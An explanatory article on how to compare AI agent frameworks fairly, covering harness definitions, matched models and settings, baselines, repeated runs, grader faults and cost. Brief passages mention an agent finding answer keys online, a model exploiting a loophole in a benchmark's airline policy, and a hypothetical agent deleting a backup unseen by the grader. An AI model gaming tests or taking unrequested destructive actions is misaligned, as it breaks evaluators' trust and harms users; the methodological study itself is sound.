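# Comparing agent frameworks fairly: baselines, repeated runs and safety violations

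## What does a benchmark comparison of agent frameworks measure?

An agent framework is software that organises one or more language-model agents into a system that carries out tasks. Well-known examples include LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, CAMEL, LlamaIndex and smolagents. Developers use them to build programs that fix bugs, search the web or handle customer requests. Papers, vendors and public leaderboards often present one framework as better than another, usually on the evidence of two benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking attempts. The meaning of the scores depends on everything that went into producing them, including the agent itself.

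### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot run a command or open a file. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. The software sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the history of the attempt and sends that history to the model in a new call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the attempt reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

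Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations, here for one agent:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here, *h* is the history at step *t*, π is the model's rule for choosing the next action, and *E* is the environment, which returns an observation *o*. The last equation adds the action and the observation to the history, which starts with only the task. In one of the paper's examples, from a planning test set in Minecraft, the agent has to make a diorite wall. It looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall, so the loop runs three times. An attempt's trajectory is the full record of it, including every model output, tool call and tool result.

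Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model picks the next step, from workflows, in which the developer's code fixes the path in advance. Some products sold as agents are workflows by this definition, so a comparison of two "agents" may be comparing an agent with a workflow.

A developer can write the basic agent loop in a few lines of code, and Anthropic recommends starting that way. A framework saves the developer from rewriting the standard code for calling models, describing tools, parsing the model's requests and chaining calls together. It also comes with defaults, which are easy to overlook. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the built-in instructions of smolagents at about 2,000 words, including worked examples and a planning procedure. The prompt in BFCL, a benchmark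 of tool calling, is about 200 words long and specifies only an output format. Someone comparing two frameworks may not know what text each one sent to the model unless they check.

The framework is one part of the harness, which is everything around the model during an evaluation, including the prompts, the tools, the rules for retrying after an error, the limits and the settings. Many papers call this the scaffold, and usage is still unsettled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one word for the whole layer because the two parts do not stay separate once the agent is running. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, does not count a framework that only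 routes messages between personas as a harness, because nothing in it acts on an outside environment.

"Harness" can also refer to an evaluation harness, the program that hands out benchmark tasks and collects the scores. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), an evaluation harness wraps an agent, while an agent harness wraps a model. So when authors write that two systems ran "in the same harness", they may mean only that the same program scored both.

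### One agent or several

A single-agent system has one model loop that does all the planning and acting. Kim and colleagues count loops, not prompts, so the system is still single-agent if the model uses twenty tools or rereads and corrects its own work. In a multi-agent system, several model loops exchange messages or pass work to one another. The number of agents is a separate choice from the framework. For instance, a developer can build either kind of system in LlamaIndex.

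Kim and colleagues distinguish four common ways of connecting several agents. The table adds the approximate number of model calls each can require on a task. In the table, *k* is the most steps one agent may take, *n* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of coordinator rounds and *d* is the number of debate rounds.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls, roughly |
|---|---|---|
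| Single agent | Nobody | *k* |
| Independent agents | Each agent reports to an aggregator, never to another agent | *nk* |
| Central coordinator | A coordinator hands out subtasks and collects the results | *rnk* |
| Peers | Every agent with every other, in rounds of debate | *dnk* |
| Mixture | A coordinator with its agents, plus some direct exchange between them | *rnk* plus the peer exchanges |

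In this version of the independent arrangement, the aggregator only joins the outputs, without voting or checking, so any gain must come from parallel exploration. A coordinator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer, but everything has to pass through the coordinator. Peers can correct each other directly, but they have to exchange more messages to do so.

Adding agents also adds computation unless experimenters compensate by giving each agent fewer steps, as Kim and colleagues did. Three agents with 20 steps each and two rounds of coordination can make about 120 calls, while a single agent with the same step limit makes 20.

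### How a score arises

A benchmark supplies tasks, an environment and a grader. Each task is an instruction with a criterion for success. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as a code repository in an isolated container or an airline's simulated database, and it must be reset to the same starting state before each attempt. The grader determines whether the attempt succeeded. It may compare the answer with a reference, compare the tool calls with an expected sequence or inspect the final state of the environment. Some graders are language models or people.

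An agent's account of the final state can differ from the state itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader can also fail to recognize a good solution. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and failed the task as written, although Anthropic thought its solution was better for the customer.

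Many benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail and report the share of tasks passed. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from real software projects, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. *AgentTime* (2026) describes two benchmarks that give partial credit. OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, gives credit for checkpoints and counts a task as complete only when the agent meets every one. PaperBench, which tests the replication of research papers, sets no pass mark. A score of 60% can therefore mean that the system completed 60 tasks in 100, or that it got a bit more than halfway on most of them and completed very few.

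"Run" is also ambiguous. It can mean one attempt at one task or one pass through the whole benchmark, and a paper that reports "three runs" should make clear which. When a system gets several attempts at each task, evaluators may require it to succeed at least once or, much more strictly, every time.

What a comparison measures also depends on its tasks. Kim and colleagues call a task "agentic" only if it requires many steps in an environment, hides some of the relevant information and forces the system to change its plan as it learns more. They criticize most evaluations of multi-agent systems for using tasks that a model can answer in a single reply. On such tasks, several agents can outvote one agent's mistake. In a long task, an early mistake affects every later step, so a win on single-reply tasks is weak evidence of how a system will do on long ones.

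*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has a compact notation for all this: a score is *S*(*m*, *c*, *j*), the result of model *m* in scaffold *c* under scorer *j*. For a comparison of frameworks it helps to write out the settings *s* and the task set *T* as well. The claim "framework X beats framework Y" then comes down to

$$\Delta = S(m, X, s, j, T) - S(m, Y, s, j, T) > 0$$

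Everything except X and Y has to match on the two sides. If the team behind X also used a newer model or allowed more retries, the difference in scores includes the effects of those changes, and the two totals alone can't separate them. Leaderboards make this mistake easy. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), published scores are usually listed with only the model's name, though changing the harness alone can move a score by more than a typical model upgrade.

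Even a clean difference between frameworks holds only for the model, settings, grader and tasks tested. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) describes two leading SWE-bench entries with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788, or 396 and 394 of 500 tasks. The first entry solved more tasks, but it might not lead if every software project in the benchmark counted equally, because some projects contribute many more tasks than others. The choice of grader can also change which model ranks first. Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a small automatic judge's labels put GPT-4o first.

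### The product question and the design question

People compare agent frameworks to answer different questions. A company choosing software wants to know which product performs better as shipped (the product question). A fair test of this leaves each product's own prompts, tools and defaults in place, because the buyer gets those too. A researcher may want to know whether one design idea, such as a second agent that reviews the first agent's work, causes an improvement (the design question). To answer this, the experimenter has to change only that idea and keep everything else the same.

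Zhu and colleagues make a similar split for models. They use an analogy from motor racing, where the rules must restrict the chassis in order to compare engines, yet nobody would choose a whole car on engine tests alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, likewise treats a standard scaffold as usually enough for comparing models, and uses leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A comparison of frameworks instead keeps the model fixed and varies some part of the harness.

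The usefulness of a framework comparison depends on how much of the harness varies. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) built the same multi-agent designs in smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex. They held the tools, the connections between agents and the step budgets constant, but kept each framework's default system prompts, tool handling and error handling. Across these tests, the choice of framework mattered about as much as the choice among three mid-priced models. This result helps someone choose a framework, but it doesn't show which defaults made the difference, so it tells a developer little about which ones to copy. Kim and colleagues instead studied the effect of design, using identical prompts, tools and budgets and varying only the model and the way the agents coordinate.

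A product result can become outdated with the next release. A design result depends on whether the common harness suits both designs, which is hard to arrange because a prompt written for one agent and given unchanged to three may suit none of them. Zhu and colleagues point out that running a rival's model in a vendor's harness mostly measures how well the model works with a stack built for another model. The same concern applies to designs. The most common problem is that authors run a product comparison but draw a conclusion about design.

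### An invented example

Suppose a research team runs a three-agent framework and a single agent once each on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The team reports that the framework solved 62 tasks and the single agent solved 57. It records no safety violations, meaning actions or results that break a rule set before the test. The team concludes that three cooperating agents work better than one.

They observed only that, on one occasion, one configuration solved five more of these 100 tasks than another did. There are four reasons to doubt that this result supports their broader conclusion.

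Three agents probably made more model calls than one and used more tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. The extra computation might account for all five tasks, with cooperation contributing nothing. The paper does not report how the single agent would have done on the same budget.

Chance can also affect the totals. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a second run of the benchmark might give the two frameworks totals of 58 and 60. With only one run per framework, nobody can tell how much the totals vary by chance.

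The zero for safety violations is also hard to interpret. The agents may have broken no rules, or nobody may have written the rules down or checked the trajectories. A grader that inspects only the finished task will pass an agent that deleted a backup along the way.

The researchers who built the winning framework also picked the benchmark, set up the single agent that lost and decided when the result was ready to publish. Even acting in good faith, people who spend months tuning their own system and an afternoon on its competitor could easily end up with a gap of five tasks.

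## What has to be the same for both frameworks?

Matching everything except the framework is difficult because each framework ships with its own prompts, method for shortening a long history and rules for retrying after an error. The experimenter has to equalise these for the design question but not for the product question. The model, machine, tasks and grader are not part of the framework, so they have to match for both questions.

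### The model and its settings

Two papers that both name "GPT-5" may have used different models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice. The finding came from running nine models on nine benchmarks in a shared evaluation harness, for a total of 21,730 attempts. Resellers that pass requests on to several providers may also serve copies of a model compressed to different degrees under one name. A framework tested in March and a rival tested in June may therefore have run on different models even if their configuration files are identical. Alternating between the two frameworks over the same weeks, through the same provider, removes most of this risk.

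Both frameworks should also connect to the model in the same way. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, through different providers, and counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests because of rate limits, so the same model could get quite different scores. Epoch AI also cites MiniMax, a model developer, which reported a 23-percentage-point gap on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own programming interface and the common one that most software supports. A framework that supports only the common interface could therefore score lower than one that supports both, and readers might wrongly attribute the difference to better planning or teamwork.

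Sampling settings are easier to match, but someone has to check them. Epoch AI found that the default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, varied between 0, 0.5 and 1 across four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond. One open model scored between 74% and 80% across different prompts and temperatures, which is within the noise for such a small test. Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, has a less predictable effect. In 21 of the 36 pairs that Kapoor and colleagues compared, higher effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily favour the framework run at higher effort.

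### Tools, prompts and the work behind them

An agent with a web search tool can sometimes find the answer key. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the reference answer in a public copy of the dataset or in a paper. If only one of two frameworks can search, or only one has a list of blocked sites, the framework with more access to such pages can win by finding the answers there. Permissions can have a similar effect, since an agent that is allowed to install packages will finish some tasks that an agent without that permission can't.

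More tools do not always help an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a report by the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when developers cut its tools from 15 to 2. The figure is self-reported, but it is a reason to doubt that giving a baseline every available tool is enough to treat it fairly.

Identical tools can also reach the model in different forms. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model misplaces a comma in a tool request. A strict parser records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request and the attempt continues. They also note that when the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, one harness drops the oldest messages and another summarises them. A fact from step 3 may therefore still be available at step 40 in only one of the systems. In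 a test of whether three agents beat one, these differences could account for the whole result.

A prompt can distort a comparison by conflicting with the benchmark's instructions or by leaking its tasks. Under AssistantBench's instructions, the agent should return an empty answer if it can't find the information. Under the instructions in the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used, it should return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Some models responded by submitting an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong. A framework without this conflict would have scored higher on the same searches. The team found a worse problem in a scaffold from the official TAU-bench repository, whose prompt included benchmark tasks as worked examples. They discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and threw out the results.

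The work put into the prompts also has to be the same. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares scaffolds written for one benchmark with a generalist scaffold that keeps the same set-up on every benchmark. The specialist won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24. Some of the specialists' advantage surely comes from good engineering, but some may come from fitting to the test, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues warn in a reanalysis of the leaderboard's data.

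The same thing can happen when authors tune only their own framework on the benchmark. Copying one prompt into both systems doesn't fix this, because the prompt was probably developed for one of them. It's better to tune both frameworks with the same number of trial runs on the same practice tasks, none of which appear in the test. Authors rarely have much reason to tune a competitor's framework that carefully, which affects how far their results can be trusted.

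### Limits, retries and hardware

Giving both frameworks the same limit can still decide which one wins. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one coding harness. The first gives the model the full conversation in order. The second shortens older tool results as the context fills up, and steps in when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a context window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt, the first configuration completely solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks and the second solved 72. The second configuration also helped three other models without modification. With a wide window, the two configurations had similar results on SWE-bench Verified and on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

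A researcher could therefore report a large win or a near tie by choosing the window. An honest researcher would base the window on the intended use or test more than one.

Step limits can also be unfair because a "step" may be one model call in one framework and a full round among several agents in another. A limit of twenty steps then allows the second framework many more model calls. A limit on elapsed time favours frameworks that work in parallel, and penalises any framework that happened to run while the provider was slow. Matching tokens and money is covered with the choice of baseline.

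Differences in how retries are handled can distort a comparison, because a total doesn't distinguish a failed connection from a failed attempt. In the invented comparison, the three-agent framework solved 62 of 100 tasks and the single agent solved 57. Suppose the provider's rate limit interrupted six of the single agent's attempts and the team counted them as failures, while the framework's code waited and tried again. The single agent then solved 57 of the 94 tasks it could attempt, or about 61%. At that rate it would have solved three or four of the other six, for a total of 60 or 61. A buyer might still prefer the framework because it includes the retry rule, but most of its lead would have come from a few lines of error handling that a developer could add to the single agent in an afternoon.

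Coding agents also need the same computing resources, because these can affect the success rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with one Claude model, one harness and six resource allocations. Under the strictest allocation, the system killed the agent's container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest allocation.

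Raising the cap to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely moved, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the cap further increased success by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were now helping the agent solve tasks. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which can use up the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which works on a small machine. Raising the cap therefore shifts the advantage from agents that need few resources to agents that can use more.

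The effect is smaller on other benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, though it has not measured this. It advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched.

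### Tasks and graders

Two scores on SWE-bench Verified may come from different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A system that solves 350 of the 500 problems scores 70%. If it would have failed all 23 omitted problems, it scores 73.4% on the remaining 477.

Tasks on the live web also change over time. Zhu and colleagues report that when another team took a fixed snapshot of the pages behind BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, it found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Where a second model plays the customer, as in tau-bench, that model also has to be the same for both frameworks.

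The last condition is that both frameworks have the same grader. People seldom suspect the grader, since it defines what counts as success, but a faulty one can change how the frameworks rank instead of shifting every score by about the same amount. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) documents such a case.

The grader of τ-bench (also spelled tau-bench) computes the correct final database for a task by resetting the database and running the reference solution, then leaves the database in that state. This is harmless in the benchmark's own program, which never reads the database again. But Chen's harness scored each attempt after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that did nothing except say goodbye could pass the database check.

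Chen corrected the scores by replaying the recorded tool calls from 4,320 attempts against a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and some agents' scores fell more than others'.

| Model behind the agent | Success, faulty grading | Success, corrected | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
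| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

The fault turned failures into passes, so it raised scores most for the agents with the most failures of that kind. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from a nominal first place to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6 points). The corrected data don't show which of the top two agents is better.

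These four agents differ in their models, but frameworks would be at least as exposed to such a fault, because they end sessions at different moments and write their final answers in different formats. Either difference can determine whether a grader works. Chen's known-answer tests are an easy protection. They check that an attempt that does nothing fails, and that both the reference solution and a correct answer in another accepted spelling pass. Since the problem in Chen's case arose in the interaction between the harness and the grader, it makes sense to run these tests separately through each framework.

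### How much the choice of harness matters

Estimates of the scaffold's total effect vary a lot. Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. It considers the choice of scaffold the largest single influence on the benchmark's results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a larger gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where GPT-5 scores 46% on the small SWE-bench set with a specialised coding scaffold and 12% with the generalist one.

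Vats and Golev found a much smaller effect on success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, the harnesses' success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly different from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

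These results are compatible. All three harnesses that Vats and Golev tested were built for coding, while the leaderboard's widest gaps come from comparing a coding scaffold with a generalist one. Fifty tasks is also a small sample, in which 8 points is four tasks, so the study could easily miss a real difference of moderate size. Its cost result is harder to attribute to chance. The harnesses also failed in different ways. With both models, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands-SDK tended to use up its turns. Success rates alone would have made the three harnesses look roughly equal.

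Cost comparisons need the same care as success rates. To show how much scaffolds matter, Kapoor and colleagues compare two runs on Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, that cost $171 and $1,577 but reached almost the same accuracy. The cheaper run used the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 and the more expensive one used Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4, so the ninefold gap combines the effects of the scaffold and the model.

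The effect of a harness also depends on the model inside it. Gundlach and colleagues, who had Claude Opus analyse the leaderboard's data under their guidance, found that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, every model was more accurate and cheaper with the specialised scaffold than with the generalist one. On GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, switching to the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A comparison that uses one model therefore supports a conclusion only about that model, and authors who want to claim more should test several.

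### Twenty-two frameworks in one set-up

In *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) tried to hold nearly everything constant across a large part of the market. They searched GitHub in July 2025 and got 1,200 repositories, which they cut to 55 by hand using criteria such as active maintenance and more than five contributors. They then kept the 22 with the most stars, forks and development activity. The team works at Tampere University in Finland, which built none of the 22.

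Every framework ran GPT-5.2 at temperature 0, with web search available. In each, the team set up one agent to solve the problem and another to check the solution, and kept the roles, prompts and verification criteria the same across frameworks. The benchmarks were BBH, which covers 27 kinds of reasoning problem; GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems; and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model could write up to 1,200 tokens on two of the benchmarks and 1,024 on the third. The team ran each question three times.

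| Framework | BBH | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen frameworks, including LangGraph, LangChain, AutoGPT, Google ADK and OpenAI's agent kit | 89.2–91.1% | 44.2–44.6% | 89.6–92.7% |
| CrewAI | 78.9% | 42.8% | 91.5% |
| MetaGPT | 72.8% | 0.0% | 91.6% |
| AutoGen | 24.1% | 4.6% | 90.9% |
| PraisonAI | 20.3% | 4.7% | 86.5% |
| Agency-Swarm | 34.6% | 37.6% | 27.5% |
| TaskWeaver | 13.9% | 7.9% | 18.7% |
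| Mastra | did not finish | 32.5% | 90.8% |
| Upsonic | did not finish | 43.3% | 67.6% |
| Camel | did not finish | did not finish | 8.8% |

Rasheed and colleagues count twelve frameworks whose three-benchmark averages lie within 1.4 points of each other, though their results list thirteen. They call this a plateau and don't treat the order within it as a meaningful ranking. That seems right, but the plateau is partly due to the study's design. The model, roles and prompts were fixed, and a model could answer each question in one reply, so a framework had little to do except pass messages. These results are weak evidence of how the thirteen would compare on a long task in a changing environment.

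The failures are more informative. Camel ran on BBH for almost 267 hours before the team stopped it, repeatedly building up histories too long for the model, cutting them down and starting again. Upsonic cost $1,434 in one day. It repeated its calls whenever it could not extract an answer in the expected format, adding earlier prompts and outputs each time. (The paper gives about 4.8 million tokens for that day, which can't be right at the usual price, because AutoGPT used 7.8 million on BBH for about $14.) AutoGen and Mastra sent so many messages between agents that they exhausted the team's API quota.

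Rasheed and colleagues conclude that memory handling, retry rules and cost control separate these frameworks more than reasoning does. This is useful for choosing a product but less reliable as a ranking of designs. The paper lists AutoGen among the frameworks that completed all three benchmarks, but also reports that it ran out of quota before finishing. If the questions it never reached were counted as wrong, its 4.6% on GSM8K mostly reflects the quota. A developer who knew AutoGen well might have set a stopping rule that prevented the problem.

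The GSM8K scores are also odd, because thirteen frameworks with quite different architectures all score between 44.2% and 44.6%. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to the base model's weakness in multi-step calculation. But their paper also cites a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and a model with that score should not miss more than half of GSM8K's school word problems.

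Something in the shared set-up is a more likely cause. The grader may have rejected correct numbers in an unexpected format, or the checking agent may have spoiled good answers. Or the model may not have written out its working. The paper reports 83,196 output tokens for 685,443 requests, fewer than one for every eight requests, and describes the outputs as mostly short labels such as "correct" or "failed". Either the log left out the model's reasoning or there wasn't any. Skipping the working would lower scores on arithmetic much more than on multiple-choice questions, which fits the pattern in the table.

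A run of GPT-5.2 without a framework would help to settle this, but the study doesn't include one. If the model alone also scored about 44% with the same prompts and grader, the frameworks would not be the cause of the low score, and reading a sample of the rejected answers would show whether the prompts or the grader was. The study's logs are public, so others can check. The averages in the abstract also need correcting. It gives 44.35% as the mean GSM8K score of the 19 frameworks that finished, but that is LangGraph's score, and the actual mean is about 35.5%.

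A fault that affects every framework equally can hide a real difference between them, although it doesn't create a false winner by itself. If half the questions fail whatever the framework does, two frameworks can differ only on the other half.

### Locking the harness or disclosing it

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a rule for comparing models on long tasks. Evaluators should either lock the harness, which means using one specified harness for every model, or vary it deliberately and run every model in every harness. In both cases they should disclose the harness they used. The second option lets them split the variation in scores *B* over models *M* and harnesses *H* into three parts:

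$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \operatorname{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big) + \operatorname{Var}_H\big(\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big) + \text{interaction}$$

The first part is how much the models differ when each model's score is averaged over all the harnesses. The second is how much the harnesses differ when each harness's score is averaged over the models. The interaction is how much a harness's advantage depends on the model.

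The last two parts matter most when comparing frameworks. Suppose framework X scores 60% with one model and 50% with another, while framework Y scores 50% with the first and 60% with the second. Neither framework is better on average, and all the variation comes from the interaction between framework and model. But a team that tested only the first model would report that X is ten points better.

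The paper argues that the choice of harness often affects results at least as much as the choice between comparable models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This is thin evidence for a general rule because it covers only one model in two harnesses, one of them built by the model's own developer. But it does show that changing the harness can shift a score by more than the gaps treated as important on leaderboards.

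For frameworks, a locked harness means keeping everything the same except the part being tested. One objection is that this handicaps any system designed around its own prompts, tools and memory. A three-agent design, for example, may depend on prompts that tell each agent what the others are doing, and a common prompt would remove that information. The paper acknowledges that every standard harness contains choices that suit some models better than others. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, and they speculate that Anthropic may be developing the two to fit each other. A neutral harness would remove that advantage, even though customers who use Claude models in Claude Code benefit from it.

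This objection is sound, but it doesn't justify comparing one system in its own harness with another in somebody else's. Evaluators can report both results, like the two SWE-bench Pro scores that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites for Claude Opus 4.5. The 45.9% from the standard scaffold is comparable with other models' scores in that scaffold. The 55.4% from Claude Code shows what the model can do in its developer's harness. Comparing that second score with a competitor's score in the standard scaffold would credit the model with 9.5 points that came with the change of harness.

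Researchers can compare two frameworks twice, first with the same prompts, tools and limits, and then with each set up as its developers recommend. If one framework leads both times, the claim that it is better is fairly robust. If it leads only in its developers' set-up, the result is about a product and should be presented that way. Gundlach and colleagues add a third option for finding the most a system can do, which is to try several scaffolds and take the best result. That comparison is fair only if every system gets the same number of tries.

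Running everything twice costs money, and some teams will only manage one set-up. They can still publish the exact model version and provider, the full prompts, the tool list, the limits, the retry rule, the machine's resources and how the system enforces them, the task list and the grader's code. The invented paper gives none of this. A reader can't tell whether the single agent lost because the other design was better, or because the single agent had a smaller machine or hit a rate limit, and another team couldn't rerun the comparison to find out.

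## Which baseline separates cooperation from extra computation?

Two frameworks can run the same model with the same tools and grader and still use very different amounts of computation. A framework with several agents nearly always uses more than one with a single agent, because each agent makes its own model calls and needs its own copy of the instructions. Each message also uses tokens twice, once when one agent writes it and again when another reads it, so *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of *m* tokens as roughly 2*m*.

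Single-agent runs can appear to use more tokens than multi-agent runs because the two were given different tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that in a competition on industrial maintenance, single-agent runs used 121,000 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as multi-agent runs. But the single-agent part of the benchmark contained the type of task that needs the most tokens.

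Extra computation can raise accuracy even if the agents never cooperate. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If it answers three times independently and the majority wins, the chance of a correct result is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

On a question with two possible answers, voting over repeated attempts makes results worse if the model is right less than half the time. With more than two possible answers, a large enough vote helps whenever the correct answer is the most common one, even if the model gives it much less than half the time. A framework with three agents could therefore beat a single attempt just because it tried three times. A test of whether cooperation helped needs to give the single agent several attempts as well.

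### The argument for controlling cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this case with an experiment on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They reran three agents with some of the highest reported scores among those with public code: LDB, LATS and Reflexion. All three test the code that the model writes. If it fails, they debug it, try other approaches or have the model reflect on its mistake before trying again. The team compared them with three much simpler baselines:

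- Retry calls the same model again, up to five times, whenever the code fails the example tests that come with the problem.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts differ more from earlier ones.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent and baseline five times. The warming baseline was about as accurate as the best of the three agents, with no significant difference between the two. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its own agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval, so there was little evidence for the popular belief that planning and reflection had caused the high scores.

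Reflection may still be useful. Retrying is unusually effective on HumanEval because a system can use the example tests to decide when to stop, and the paper leaves open whether the more elaborate methods help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. It mainly concludes that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about finding better designs, because retrying can raise accuracy even when the design is no better.

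Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against cost. An agent is on the plot's Pareto frontier if no other agent is significantly better on both. Several of the same researchers later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and other evaluators have adopted the idea. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for cheaply testing changes to coding agents, treats reporting score and cost together as settled practice. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a money budget for each run of a security agent and calculates how the success rate changes as the budget rises from zero to that limit.

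### Debate against a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured repetition and cooperation separately within one design. In their debates, five copies of a model answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The baseline is a vote on the same five independent answers, without the reading and revising.

They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks of questions with short answers. Averaged over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, one run had an accuracy of 0.670, a vote over five had 0.747, and a two-round debate had 0.715. A paper that compared debate with one run would report a gain of 0.045. Compared with the vote, debate lost about 0.03. The apparent gain splits into two parts (differences taken before rounding):

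$$\underbrace{+0.045}_{\text{debate minus one run}} = \underbrace{+0.076}_{\text{vote minus one run}} \; \underbrace{-\,0.031}_{\text{debate minus vote}}$$

Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 pairs and tied in one. Much of the average loss comes from Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Without that pair, the average loss is about 0.016. The results are therefore better evidence that debate added nothing here than that it does harm. Extending the debate from two rounds to five lowered the average score for both models.

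Choi and colleagues explain this mathematically with a model in which an agent has a weight for each possible answer and adds 1 to that weight whenever it sees the answer, including its own. Suppose an agent and its peers each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each answers correctly 60% of the time. If the agent sees five answers, three are right on average. Its expected weights become 6 and 4, so it still answers correctly 60% of the time. Individual debates drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

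The result depends on the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. This assumption would not hold for a model that can recognise a good argument, and Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

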